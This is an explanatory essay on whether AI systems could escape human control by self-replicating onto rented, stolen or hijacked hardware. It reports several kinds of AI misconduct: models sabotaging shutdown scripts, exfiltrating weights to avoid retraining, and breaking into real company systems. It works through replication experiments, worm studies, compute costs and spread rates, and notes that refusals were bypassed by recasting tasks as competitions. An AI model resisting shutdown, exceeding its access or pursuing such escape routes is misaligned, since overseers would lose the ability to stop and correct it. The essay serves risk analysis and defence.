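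METR's assessment is also getting old, since it covers the models of early 2026. METR warned then that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". Developers are trying hard to improve the strategic judgement those models lacked, because customers want it.

### Do models resist being switched off?

None of these incidents began with an AI trying to avoid shutdown. The best-known evidence that models might try this is still Palisade Research's 2025 experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 usually sabotaged a shutdown script, but rarely did so when instructed to allow the shutdown.

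People interpret these results in two ways, which can both be true. One interpretation is that o3 was trying to finish its task and treated the script as an obstacle. The large drop after a clear instruction supports this. The other is that the exceptions are alarming, because an off switch that fails 7% of the time after a direct order is unreliable.

The Hugging Face incident supports the explanation based on tasks. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their chance of a passing score, so that the others could learn from the result. In one exchange that Wijk and colleagues found, an agent approved such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". Another agent, with a large budget left, hesitated and then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

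This roughly matches the calculation about disabling an off switch, which predicts that an agent that expects to gain almost nothing from continuing has almost no reason to resist being stopped. That isn't very reassuring when hundreds of agents are working towards similar ends, because an owner may switch off one of them without resistance while the others continue the project.

The Mythos 5 incident makes it harder to dismiss alarming test results, as sceptics often do, on the grounds that the model could tell it was in a test. When Anthropic recreated the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated, but Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems.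 In further experiments, Mythos 5 stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

These tests measured recklessness, and nobody was trying to switch the models off. They suggest that training can reduce reckless behaviour a good deal without eliminating it. In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 did nearly the opposite of resisting shutdown. It tried to abandon its task, and broke into other people's systems only after that failed.

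## Can an AI obtain computers its owners never gave it?

In the 2026 incidents, the models kept running on machines their developers owned or rented, so the developers could stop them once they checked. Shutting down those machines would not be enough if an AI had a working copy of itself on self-provisioned compute, meaning computing power it rents, steals or otherwise obtains.

In 2024 METR described this danger as rogue replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise METR's threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. They say that until recently even the leading models could not complete every step. But models' scores on replication tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Open-weight models have also become good enough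 that an agent may not need to steal any weights.

AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

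### Renting, asking and stealing

An AI could rent a computer, get a person to supply one, or take over someone else's. These routes have different requirements, and different people could block each one.

| Route | Money | Identity | Access | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a server | Rent for as long as the copy runs | An account in somebody's name and a means of payment | An ordinary internet connection | The cloud provider, or a bank or payment company |
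| Getting a person to supply one | The helper's | The helper's | Contact with someone willing, or someone who doesn't know what they are helping | The helper, or a cloud provider if the helper rents the machine |
| Taking over someone else's | Almost none | None | A machine with a security weakness and enough accelerator memory | The machine's owner, or whoever runs its network |

All three routes also require weights. An agent that runs on a closed model would first have to copy its weights out of the developer's servers. It could copy the rest of its software without them, but that copy would still send its requests to the developer and would stop working when the developer turned the model off. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses mainly open-weight models for this reason. An agent that runs on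 an open-weight model can download another copy of it. An agent on a closed model could also download an open-weight model, but the escaped system would then be a different and usually weaker model with the same instructions.

Renting servers is probably the least conspicuous way for an AI to obtain computers, because cloud providers rent them out for running language models every day and one more customer would not look odd. A provider that became suspicious could suspend the account, and a bank could stop the payments.

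Getting help from a person is the easiest route for a small open-weight model, because the helper can run it at home without asking anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, or because they believe it would be better if people had less control over AI. Someone with a strong emotional attachment to an AI might also want to remove its restrictions for ethical reasons. Nobody knows how common these motives are. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o in 2025 could only put pressure on OpenAI, because they didn't have the weights. If the weights had been public, some of them would probably have run the model themselves, and OpenAI couldn't have retired it.

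Taking over a machine avoids the rent and the identity check, but it limits the AI to machines that are both badly protected and powerful enough. The routes also overlap, since an agent that steals the password to a company's cloud account can rent servers at the company's expense.

### Moving the weights

The size of a large model's weights does not delay an AI for long. At 1 gigabit per second, a trillion-parameter model with a terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours to transfer. The largest model that Air and colleagues' agents copied was about 119 GB, which takes about 16 minutes at the same speed.

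A developer that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a terabyte leave. But only the first transfer has to leave the developer's network, because each copy can then pass the weights on. If every copy sent them to one new machine at a time, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours, growing from one to 1,024 in about 22 hours. At 13 accelerators each, those copies would need 13,312 accelerators. Getting that many would be much harder for an AI than sending the files.

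### What a copy has to earn

A copy on a rented server lasts only as long as someone pays the rent. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s, a common data centre accelerator, at $5–8 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight would cost $20–32 an hour, or about $480–770 a day.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current spot price of one H100. That implies a lower price of about $16,700 a year for one H100, or roughly $365 a day for eight. So a copy on one of these servers would have to bring in between $365 and $770 a day to stay online.

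A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model fits at half a byte per parameter (500 GB), but at one byte per parameter the copy would need two servers and twice the income.

Suppose a server rents for $600 a day. A copy of an AI that starts with $5,000 of stolen money and earns $300 a day will run out of money after about 17 days. A copy that earns $1,200 a day can afford a second server, and if a second copy running there earns as much as the first, they can soon pay for more.

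Patel argued that an AI as good as a human software engineer, running on a single H100, could earn more than $250,000 a year at current wages, which would easily cover its rent. But this assumes that employers would pay it like a person, and they probably wouldn't if the model were open-weight. Anyone could rent the same server, run the same model and charge slightly more than the rent. A rogue copy doing honest work would have to compete with them while hiding its identity. A stolen copy of a leading closed model would have fewer competitors, and fraud might pay better than honest work, but theft and fraud would both give more people a reason to look for the copy. Patel also expects computing power to become much more expensive as AI improves, which would raise the rent.

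Small models cost far less to run. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, runs on one A100, an older accelerator that Air and colleagues price at $1–2 an hour. A copy might earn the $24–48 a day it costs to run by doing odd jobs, but it would also be much less capable than a larger model, so it might be worse at finding work.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported tests of only the copying step. They built 32 AI systems, each combining a different model with the same software for planning and typing commands. They gave each system access to a target device and told it to replicate itself, without explaining how. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its software was running and responding to requests.

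Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 of them managed to replicate. Larger models tended to do better. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. A model with 14 billion parameters is small enough to run on a personal computer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks and concluded that those models were far from able to replicate themselves. The software around the models may explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' software prompted the model to work out what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. A reassuring test result may therefore not hold if someone else runs the same model with better software.

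RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into smaller skills: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing them on new machines and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, with a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded.

RepliBench scored models generously, by whether they succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has about a 52% chance of doing so (1 − 0.93¹⁰). RepliBench also scored the skills separately, while a real agent would need all of them in a row. An agent with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four about 6% of the time.

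### Identity checks

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps in self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent a cloud server. They also include a chart of the institute's results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well at tasks related to obtaining compute. Both findings can be true if the models were good at using a cloud account but bad at opening one.

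The finding about identity checks may be out of date, since models have improved a lot since the tests behind it. But unlike most obstacles, these checks can't automatically be passed by being clever. A check may require a passport, a live video of a face or a bank account. An AI has none of these, so it would have to forge them or find a person to provide them, and paying somebody to open an account may be easier than fooling the check.

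An AI could also get around the check by using a stolen account, because the account's owner has already passed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained hundreds of passwords and keys. They weren't trying to rent servers, but an agent that was might well find a cloud password among that many.

Governments could require cloud companies to check customers' identities more strictly, but even a perfect check would apply only to rented machines. It would not stop an AI from breaking into a university's server or running on a supporter's gaming PC.

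### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, which also ran the experiment in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown script. In May 2026 they reported tests in which agents had to break into a server and then copy a model to it. The researchers told the agents to do this and named the target, which ran a web application with one known type of flaw, but the agents had to find the flaw themselves. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

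The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. The success rates that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude the many runs that ended when the model refused to take part.

| Model | What it copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
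| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
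| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The 81% figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which Claude, when it didn't refuse, broke into an easy target and set up someone else's model there, not a copy of itself. Anthropic's own model would not have escaped, but the result still counts against the hardware argument, because the machine ends up running an AI that its owner never installed.

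The Claude models improved almost entirely at the installation step. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a model working in only two. Opus 4.5 gained full control in all 37 and got a model working in six. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 and got a model working in 29. So the older models could already hack these targets easily but lacked skill at setting up software. Developers can't easily withhold that skill, because customers pay for it.

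Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different type of flaw on each of the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American machine, then installed and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

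This was a single chain, so it is good evidence that such a chain is possible but poor evidence of how often one would work. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the tests on one target, three steps in a row would all succeed about 4% of the time. In a related test on simulated machines, where the agent had to launch the next attacker itself, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

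An AI that fails two times in three can still spread if it gets enough tries. The number of copies grows if each makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack at least four suitable machines to average more than one success. At 81%, two would be enough. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days before companies detect an intrusion. If those numbers held outside the laboratory, a copy would usually have time for four attempts, and the harder part would be finding four suitable machines.

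### A worm that thinks with its victims' computers

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one accelerator with 80 GB of memory.

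The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained high-level access to 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

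Single attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. Clark estimates that an attempt to take over a machine had about a 37% chance of working from start to finish. He multiplied the success rates for the three stages: about 80% for finding the weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy. The 53% is an average that counts every machine equally. Guan and colleagues also report that 44% of individual exploitation attempts succeeded, which gives more weight to machines that resisted many attempts. Using that figure would lower Clark's estimate to about 31%.

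The worm made up for some failed attempts by retrying, since another copy could attack the same machine later with a different plan. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 75% of the time. The worm reached less than 75% of the machines in a week, probably because some were much harder to break into than others.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training data ended. Three of the machines had such flaws, which were made public in April and May 2026. The researchers gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that takes a month to install a security update would have been exposed for most of that time.

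The experiment was least realistic in the part that matters most for the hardware argument, which is how the worm got its computing power. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to run its model on accelerators it had taken over, with copies on weaker machines sending their requests to those accelerators. In the 15 main runs, however, the model ran on a pool of 30 accelerators that the researchers provided, because they didn't have enough to equip every simulated network. The worm spread, but it did not have to obtain the computing power to run its model.

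They tested that step separately by giving the worm administrator passwords for five machines with real accelerators and asking it to set up its own model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Copying itself without the model, which is simpler, worked in 30 of 32. So the worm could probably have kept itself supplied with computing power, but Palisade's chain is better evidence that an AI can break into a machine, run on it and break into another from there.

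As Guan and colleagues point out, each new machine a worm like this infects costs the attacker nothing, since the owner pays for the hardware and the electricity. The worm was slow, though, and took about five days to reach half of the network because the model had to do so much reasoning about each target. Defenders would have more time to respond than they get with an ordinary worm, at least until models and chips get faster.

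The experiment also gives some support to the hardware argument. The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failure, and the researchers assumed that it could disable any safeguard on a machine it controlled. So they put the controls in the software underneath the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't reach them, and it never got out. People who know which machines an AI is on, and who prepare for it to misbehave, can apparently contain it. This doesn't apply to a company that doesn't know it has been infected.

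### Weak targets and willing models

One objection to these experiments is that the researchers made them easy. Each server in Palisade's tests had no defences and one simple flaw, which exposed a password. The servers also had the right accelerators and enough disk space. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one weakness and could reach all the others, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Page (2026) reports in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts do not think the worm is a reason to panic.

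This is a good reason not to apply the success rates to real networks. An AI that gets into 81% of servers built to be broken into might get into very few that a competent security team protects. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable accelerators and that a model can reach and break into, a search their agents never had to make.

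Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15–20 million data-centre accelerators in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. If 0.1% of 15 million (an invented share) were badly protected and reachable, those 15,000 accelerators could hold 15,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. They could hold at most about 1,150 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and in practice far fewer, because each copy needs 13 accelerators with fast connections between them. The need for accelerators may also become less of a limit, since Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models could be months away from spreading between household gadgets, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

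The objection about weak targets has been less convincing since July 2026, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with a security team. Those agents didn't install copies of their model anywhere, and nobody has reported an AI doing so on a stranger's computer of its own accord. But leading models have now broken into real companies, and weaker models have copied themselves onto easy targets, so it would be risky to assume that no model can break into a real company and copy itself there.

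The other objection is that the researchers told the models to replicate, so the experiments measured their ability to do so rather than their inclination. The evidence on inclination is more reassuring. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' ability rose. Many models also refused. GPT-5.4 turned down 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B turned down 77 of its first 124.

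Pan and colleagues saw cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had access to a computer cluster. All of these situations were artificial, so they are better evidence of what could trigger the behaviour than of how common it is.

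An AI might also take more computers just to finish its task. If a model runs short of compute halfway through a hard problem and finds a password for someone else's server, it might use that server even if it has no desire to survive.

A person can instruct an open-weight model to look for new computers, a simpler danger that the objection about instructions misses. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and that presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get past their refusals. Someone with the weights can also remove the safety training altogether. A criminal who wants a worm will do this on purpose, and the worm will then keep looking for new computers whether or not the model would have done so without being told.

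## How capable could an AI be on scattered, cheap machines?

Data centre accelerators are scarce and expensive, but homes and offices are full of cheaper computers, many with poor security. Nobody could switch them all off at once. A defender of the hardware argument could concede this but argue that an AI on such machines would be too slow or too weak to do much harm.

The claim that control of the hardware keeps AI under human control looks strong for the very largest models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, cites estimates that some leading models have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down. The newsletter Import AI (2025) noted that the demand for compute gives a small number of providers significant control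 over the largest systems. But smaller models keep getting better, and engineers have found ways to run a model across several machines that are each too small for it.

### Splitting a model by layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has its own share of the weights and does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. After the last layer, the model picks the next word fragment, or token, then goes through all the layers again to pick the one after.

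If a model doesn't fit in one machine's memory, someone can put its first few layers on one machine, the next few on a second, and so on. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pipeline parallelism. The weights stay where they are, and only intermediate results travel between machines, usually a few kilobytes per token.

With n machines, the time to produce one token is

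T = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

where each c is the time one machine spends computing its layers, and each h is the time its result takes to reach the next machine. (The last hop carries the finished token back to the first machine.) The speed is 1/T tokens per second. The times add up because each machine has to wait for the one before it, and the first can't start on a new token until the last has finished the old one. So adding machines makes room for a bigger model but doesn't make a single stream of text come out any faster.

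Suppose 15 machines each compute for 10 milliseconds per token. In one office, where a hop might take 1 millisecond, a token takes 165 milliseconds, or about 6 tokens per second. If the machines are in different cities and a hop takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 900 milliseconds, or 1.1 tokens per second. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) found that on real office computers, the network round trip for each token became the main source of delay.

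A small model can reduce that delay by guessing several tokens ahead. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, so they share one trip around the network. This works only if enough guesses are right. On one Intel graphics chip, the obvious way of discarding wrong guesses took about 48 milliseconds each time, which could make this method slower than generating tokens one at a time.

A group of machines is also limited by its weakest one. *Voltron* (2026) found that if engineers divide a model evenly among unequal devices, such as phones of different ages, the one with the least memory can make the whole run fail. *HALO* (2026) notes that the slowest device leaves the others idle, and that without a time limit a machine would wait forever for data lost on a bad connection. Machines in people's homes also get unplugged. If each of 15 machines is on 95% of the time, independently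 of the others, all 15 are on at once only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Keeping spare copies of each layer would help but would require more machines.

### Fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried splitting a model across some of the cheapest computers on sale. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory, for about $55 apiece and connected them to one local network. On these they ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 26 GB, or about 1.7 GB per box.

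The model produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes, and a full day yields about 33,700 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words. This version of Gemma uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and it would probably have been slower if it used more.

The 2.6 seconds work out at about 170 milliseconds per box. Hops on a local network usually take a few milliseconds, so most of the delay was probably the boxes' own computing, and scattering them would add relatively little. If every hop took 50 milliseconds longer, a token would take 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, and the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens per second. The same network delay would slow faster machines by a much larger proportion, because they spend less time computing each token.

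According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed account of the study on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), each box handled two layers of the model, which the researchers divided up and installed themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such hardware can run a fairly capable model, but it doesn't show whether an AI could have set up the system.

In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, try to get another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, working on hardware it had not been prepared for. The nine types of hardware included a Mac, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia hobbyist board. Qwen succeeded on eight of them. This matters because ordinary malware tends to fail on any device its author didn't plan for, and because installation also held back older models in Palisade's tests.

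Small models got better at the setup task when they could leave notes for their successors. In the first generation, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 45% of the time. Later generations, which had their predecessors' error logs and debugging notes, succeeded 61–84% of the time with the same weights. Access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model got too confused to write useful questions.

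### Spreading without help

In the last experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole process. They set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, get into them, copy its files across, start Llama 3.1 8B and launch the new copy. With Z.ai's GLM-5.2 controlling the worm, it reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

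GLM-5.2 is much too large for a TV box, and it ran on a separate server throughout. The model that spread was Llama 3.1 8B, which was not making the decisions and almost certainly couldn't have. Shutting down the server running GLM-5.2 would therefore have stopped the worm from spreading and left the copies of Llama with nothing directing them.

Getting in was also very easy because the researchers left a debugging port open with no password. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they therefore treat the results as an upper bound. The researchers also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

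Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was much harsher. Nolan quotes his complaint that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines had no login. He is right that the 4-out-of-5 result shouldn't be read as a success rate for real homes. The criticism has less force against the TV boxes, which were used to test whether the hardware could run the model at all. The missing login is also less artificial than it sounds, because criminals have already taken over enormous numbers of cheap devices like these.

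Zhou and Freeman expect the gap between large and small models to close quickly. If models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. This is an extrapolation, and a model that matches GLM-5.2 on tests may still do worse on a long, messy task.

Even if the forecast is right, a small model would do the work much more slowly on TV boxes than GLM-5.2 did on a server. Suppose setting up one new group of boxes takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and typing. At 0.39 tokens per second, that would take about three days, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double in a matter of days. Starting from one group of 15 boxes and doubling every three days, the worm would need 17 doublings, or 51 days,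 to reach two million boxes. This assumes that it never ran short of easy targets and that nobody tried to stop it.

### What two million boxes add up to

A botnet of two million devices is realistic, because one called Kimwolf infected more than that at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total.

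华尔街见闻 reports a higher figure, 80,000 tokens per second, and equates it with 40 H100 accelerators. That implies 0.6 tokens per second for each group, about 50% more than the 0.39 the researchers measured, and the article doesn't explain the difference. It could come from assuming faster devices, or from having each group work on several requests at once, so that a box computes its layers for one request while it waits for its next turn on another. If the boxes had enough working memory to handle 15 requests this way, a group could in theory approach 6 tokens per second in total, although each request would still run at 0.39. A total of 80,000 is therefore possible, but it doesn't follow from the measured speed.

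The difference hardly affects the comparison with a data centre. If 40 H100s produce 80,000 tokens per second, 26 would produce 52,000. Two million hijacked boxes therefore produce as much as 26 to 40 H100s, or four to five ordinary servers. Those chips would cost roughly $1,200 to $3,800 a day at the rental prices in the previous section, while the boxes would cost $110 million to buy new. A company with 10,000 H100s would have at least 250 times the botnet's output.

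An accelerator outperforms the boxes by so much partly because its memory is much faster and it can serve many users each time it reads through the weights. A criminal or an AI with a few thousand dollars a day to spend would do much better to rent accelerators. The advantages of the boxes are that their owners pay for the electricity and no cloud company can close the account.

The low speed matters more for some tasks than for others. A scam message of 200 words is about 270 tokens, so one group of boxes could write one every 12 minutes. All 133,000 groups together could write more than 16 million a day, each tailored to its recipient. But finding and exploiting an unfamiliar flaw in a well-protected system may take a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last. If the chain takes a million tokens, one group needs about a month, and the target may have fixed the flaw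 by then. Using more groups allows many different attempts at once but doesn't shorten the chain.

A leading model would do even worse on these boxes. At half a byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters take up 2,500 GB. If the model has 100 layers (a plausible number, though companies rarely publish it), each layer takes up 25 GB. With 3 GB free on each box, each layer would have to be split across about nine boxes. One copy of the model would therefore need about 900 boxes, and some of them would always be off. The boxes sharing a layer would have to combine their partial results before the model could continue, usually twice per layer, or 200 times per token. At 50 milliseconds each, these exchanges would take 10 seconds per token, not counting computation, so 1,000 tokens would take almost three hours.

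### Smaller models, better machines

An AI could avoid the network by using a model small enough to run on one device. Saxton tried this on the single-board computer that controls the lights at home, which has 4 GB of memory, like the TV boxes. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, shrunk to a 768 MB file, wrote about 13 tokens per second while the computer kept doing its normal job. That is about 33 times as fast as the 15 boxes.

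It was also much less reliable. Saxton gave it three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for anything else. It set the kitchen light correctly and worked out that "about a third" meant 33%, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't one of the three. It passed six of eight checks. Saxton wanted to try the 4-billion-parameter version, which would probably have done better, but it needed about 3.6 GB and the board had only 3 GB to spare.

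Better machines reduce this trade-off. A single Intel office PC runs Llama 3.1 8B at a few tens of tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second each, 10,000 such PCs would produce 200,000 tokens per second, almost four times as much as two million TV boxes running the larger model. The table compares how long one copy would take in each case. The speed for the rented server is an assumption, and real speeds vary a lot with the model.

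| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Time for 1,000 tokens | Time for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman) | 26 billion parameters | 0.39 | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| One home-control board (Saxton) | 1 billion | 13 | 77 seconds | 21 hours |
| One office PC | 8 billion | 20 | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| Rented server with eight H100s | Up to about a trillion | 50 (assumed) | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |

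Gaming PCs are better still, because a single graphics card can hold a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, about the same size as the one that needed 15 TV boxes. So the claim that scattered hardware keeps an AI weak is right for TV boxes but much less convincing for well-equipped home computers. The claim also assumes that small models will stay weak.

### Could a scattered system train itself?

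An AI on scattered machines would be more worrying if it could also train, since it might then improve without anyone's help. Training is much harder to spread out than inference. In the simplest method, each machine trains on different examples and, after every step, shares its proposed correction to every weight. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, each machine would have to send 20 GB per step. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need about 27 minutes to do that, or about five years over 100,000 steps.

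In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests with eight sites, this matched the ordinary method while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, it would cut the sending time from five years to under four days.

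Several groups have since used related methods over the internet. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. In May 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because much of the work is inference, in which each machine can attempt problems separately and send back only the results. In March 2026 another project released Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text.

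These models are still small by the leading companies' standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading model from mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a thousand times as many. The participants in these projects also supplied data centre accelerators rather than cheap machines. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a TV box with 4 GB could by itself train a model of at most about 250 million parameters.

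Suppose, generously, that two million TV boxes could do as much training as 40 H100s, and that each H100 managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The boxes would take almost a year to train Covenant-72B and about 1,000 years to train Grok 4. The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and even they faced shortages of memory chips and electrical equipment. According to the article, whether compute would limit a self-improving AI is still debated. A clever enough system might find much more efficient training methods, but it would have far less hardware for testing them than the companies do.

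Small adjustments take far less computation. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one H100 could do in about two minutes. An AI that got hold of a single accelerator could therefore train a small model on a record of its own successes. That might make the model better at a narrow job, such as breaking into one brand of router, but it would not come close to turning a weak model into a leading one.

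### The next model to download

A scattered AI can improve more easily by waiting for someone to release a better open-weight model and downloading it. The developer pays for the training, and the download looks like thousands of others.

How much an AI would gain depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the most relevant skill for a system that has to break into its next computer.

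That estimate is for the best open-weight models, which generally need a server with several accelerators. A model that runs on a gaming PC or a chain of TV boxes has to be much smaller, so it is further behind. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. GLM-5.2 was already in use in July, so small models seem to trail large open-weight ones by five months or more. Together, the two gaps put small models roughly a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, although both gaps could easily change.

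By that estimate, a model about as good at hacking as the best closed models of July 2026 could fit on one gaming PC by the middle of 2027. It would run more slowly than a model in a data centre, and in fewer copies than a large AI company can run, but those closed models were already good enough to break into Hugging Face.

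## Could an AI be stopped once it has spread or runs abroad?

An AI that has spread to thousands of machines still runs on hardware, and the owner of each machine can switch it off. But the copies may keep multiplying while the owners are finding out about them, so stopping the AI requires removing copies faster than new ones appear.

### How fast defenders would have to work

Suppose the number of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) each day. If defenders remove a share r of the copies each day, the total shrinks only if

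(1 − r) × 2^(1/d) < 1, which means r > 1 − 2^(−1/d).

Zhou and Freeman expected the number of copies of a worm on cheap TV boxes to double within days. If the number doubles every three days, it grows by 26% a day, and defenders have to remove more than about 21% of the copies each day to reduce it.

| Doubling time | Daily removal needed to stop growth | Growth during a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|
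| 12 hours | 75% | About a millionfold |
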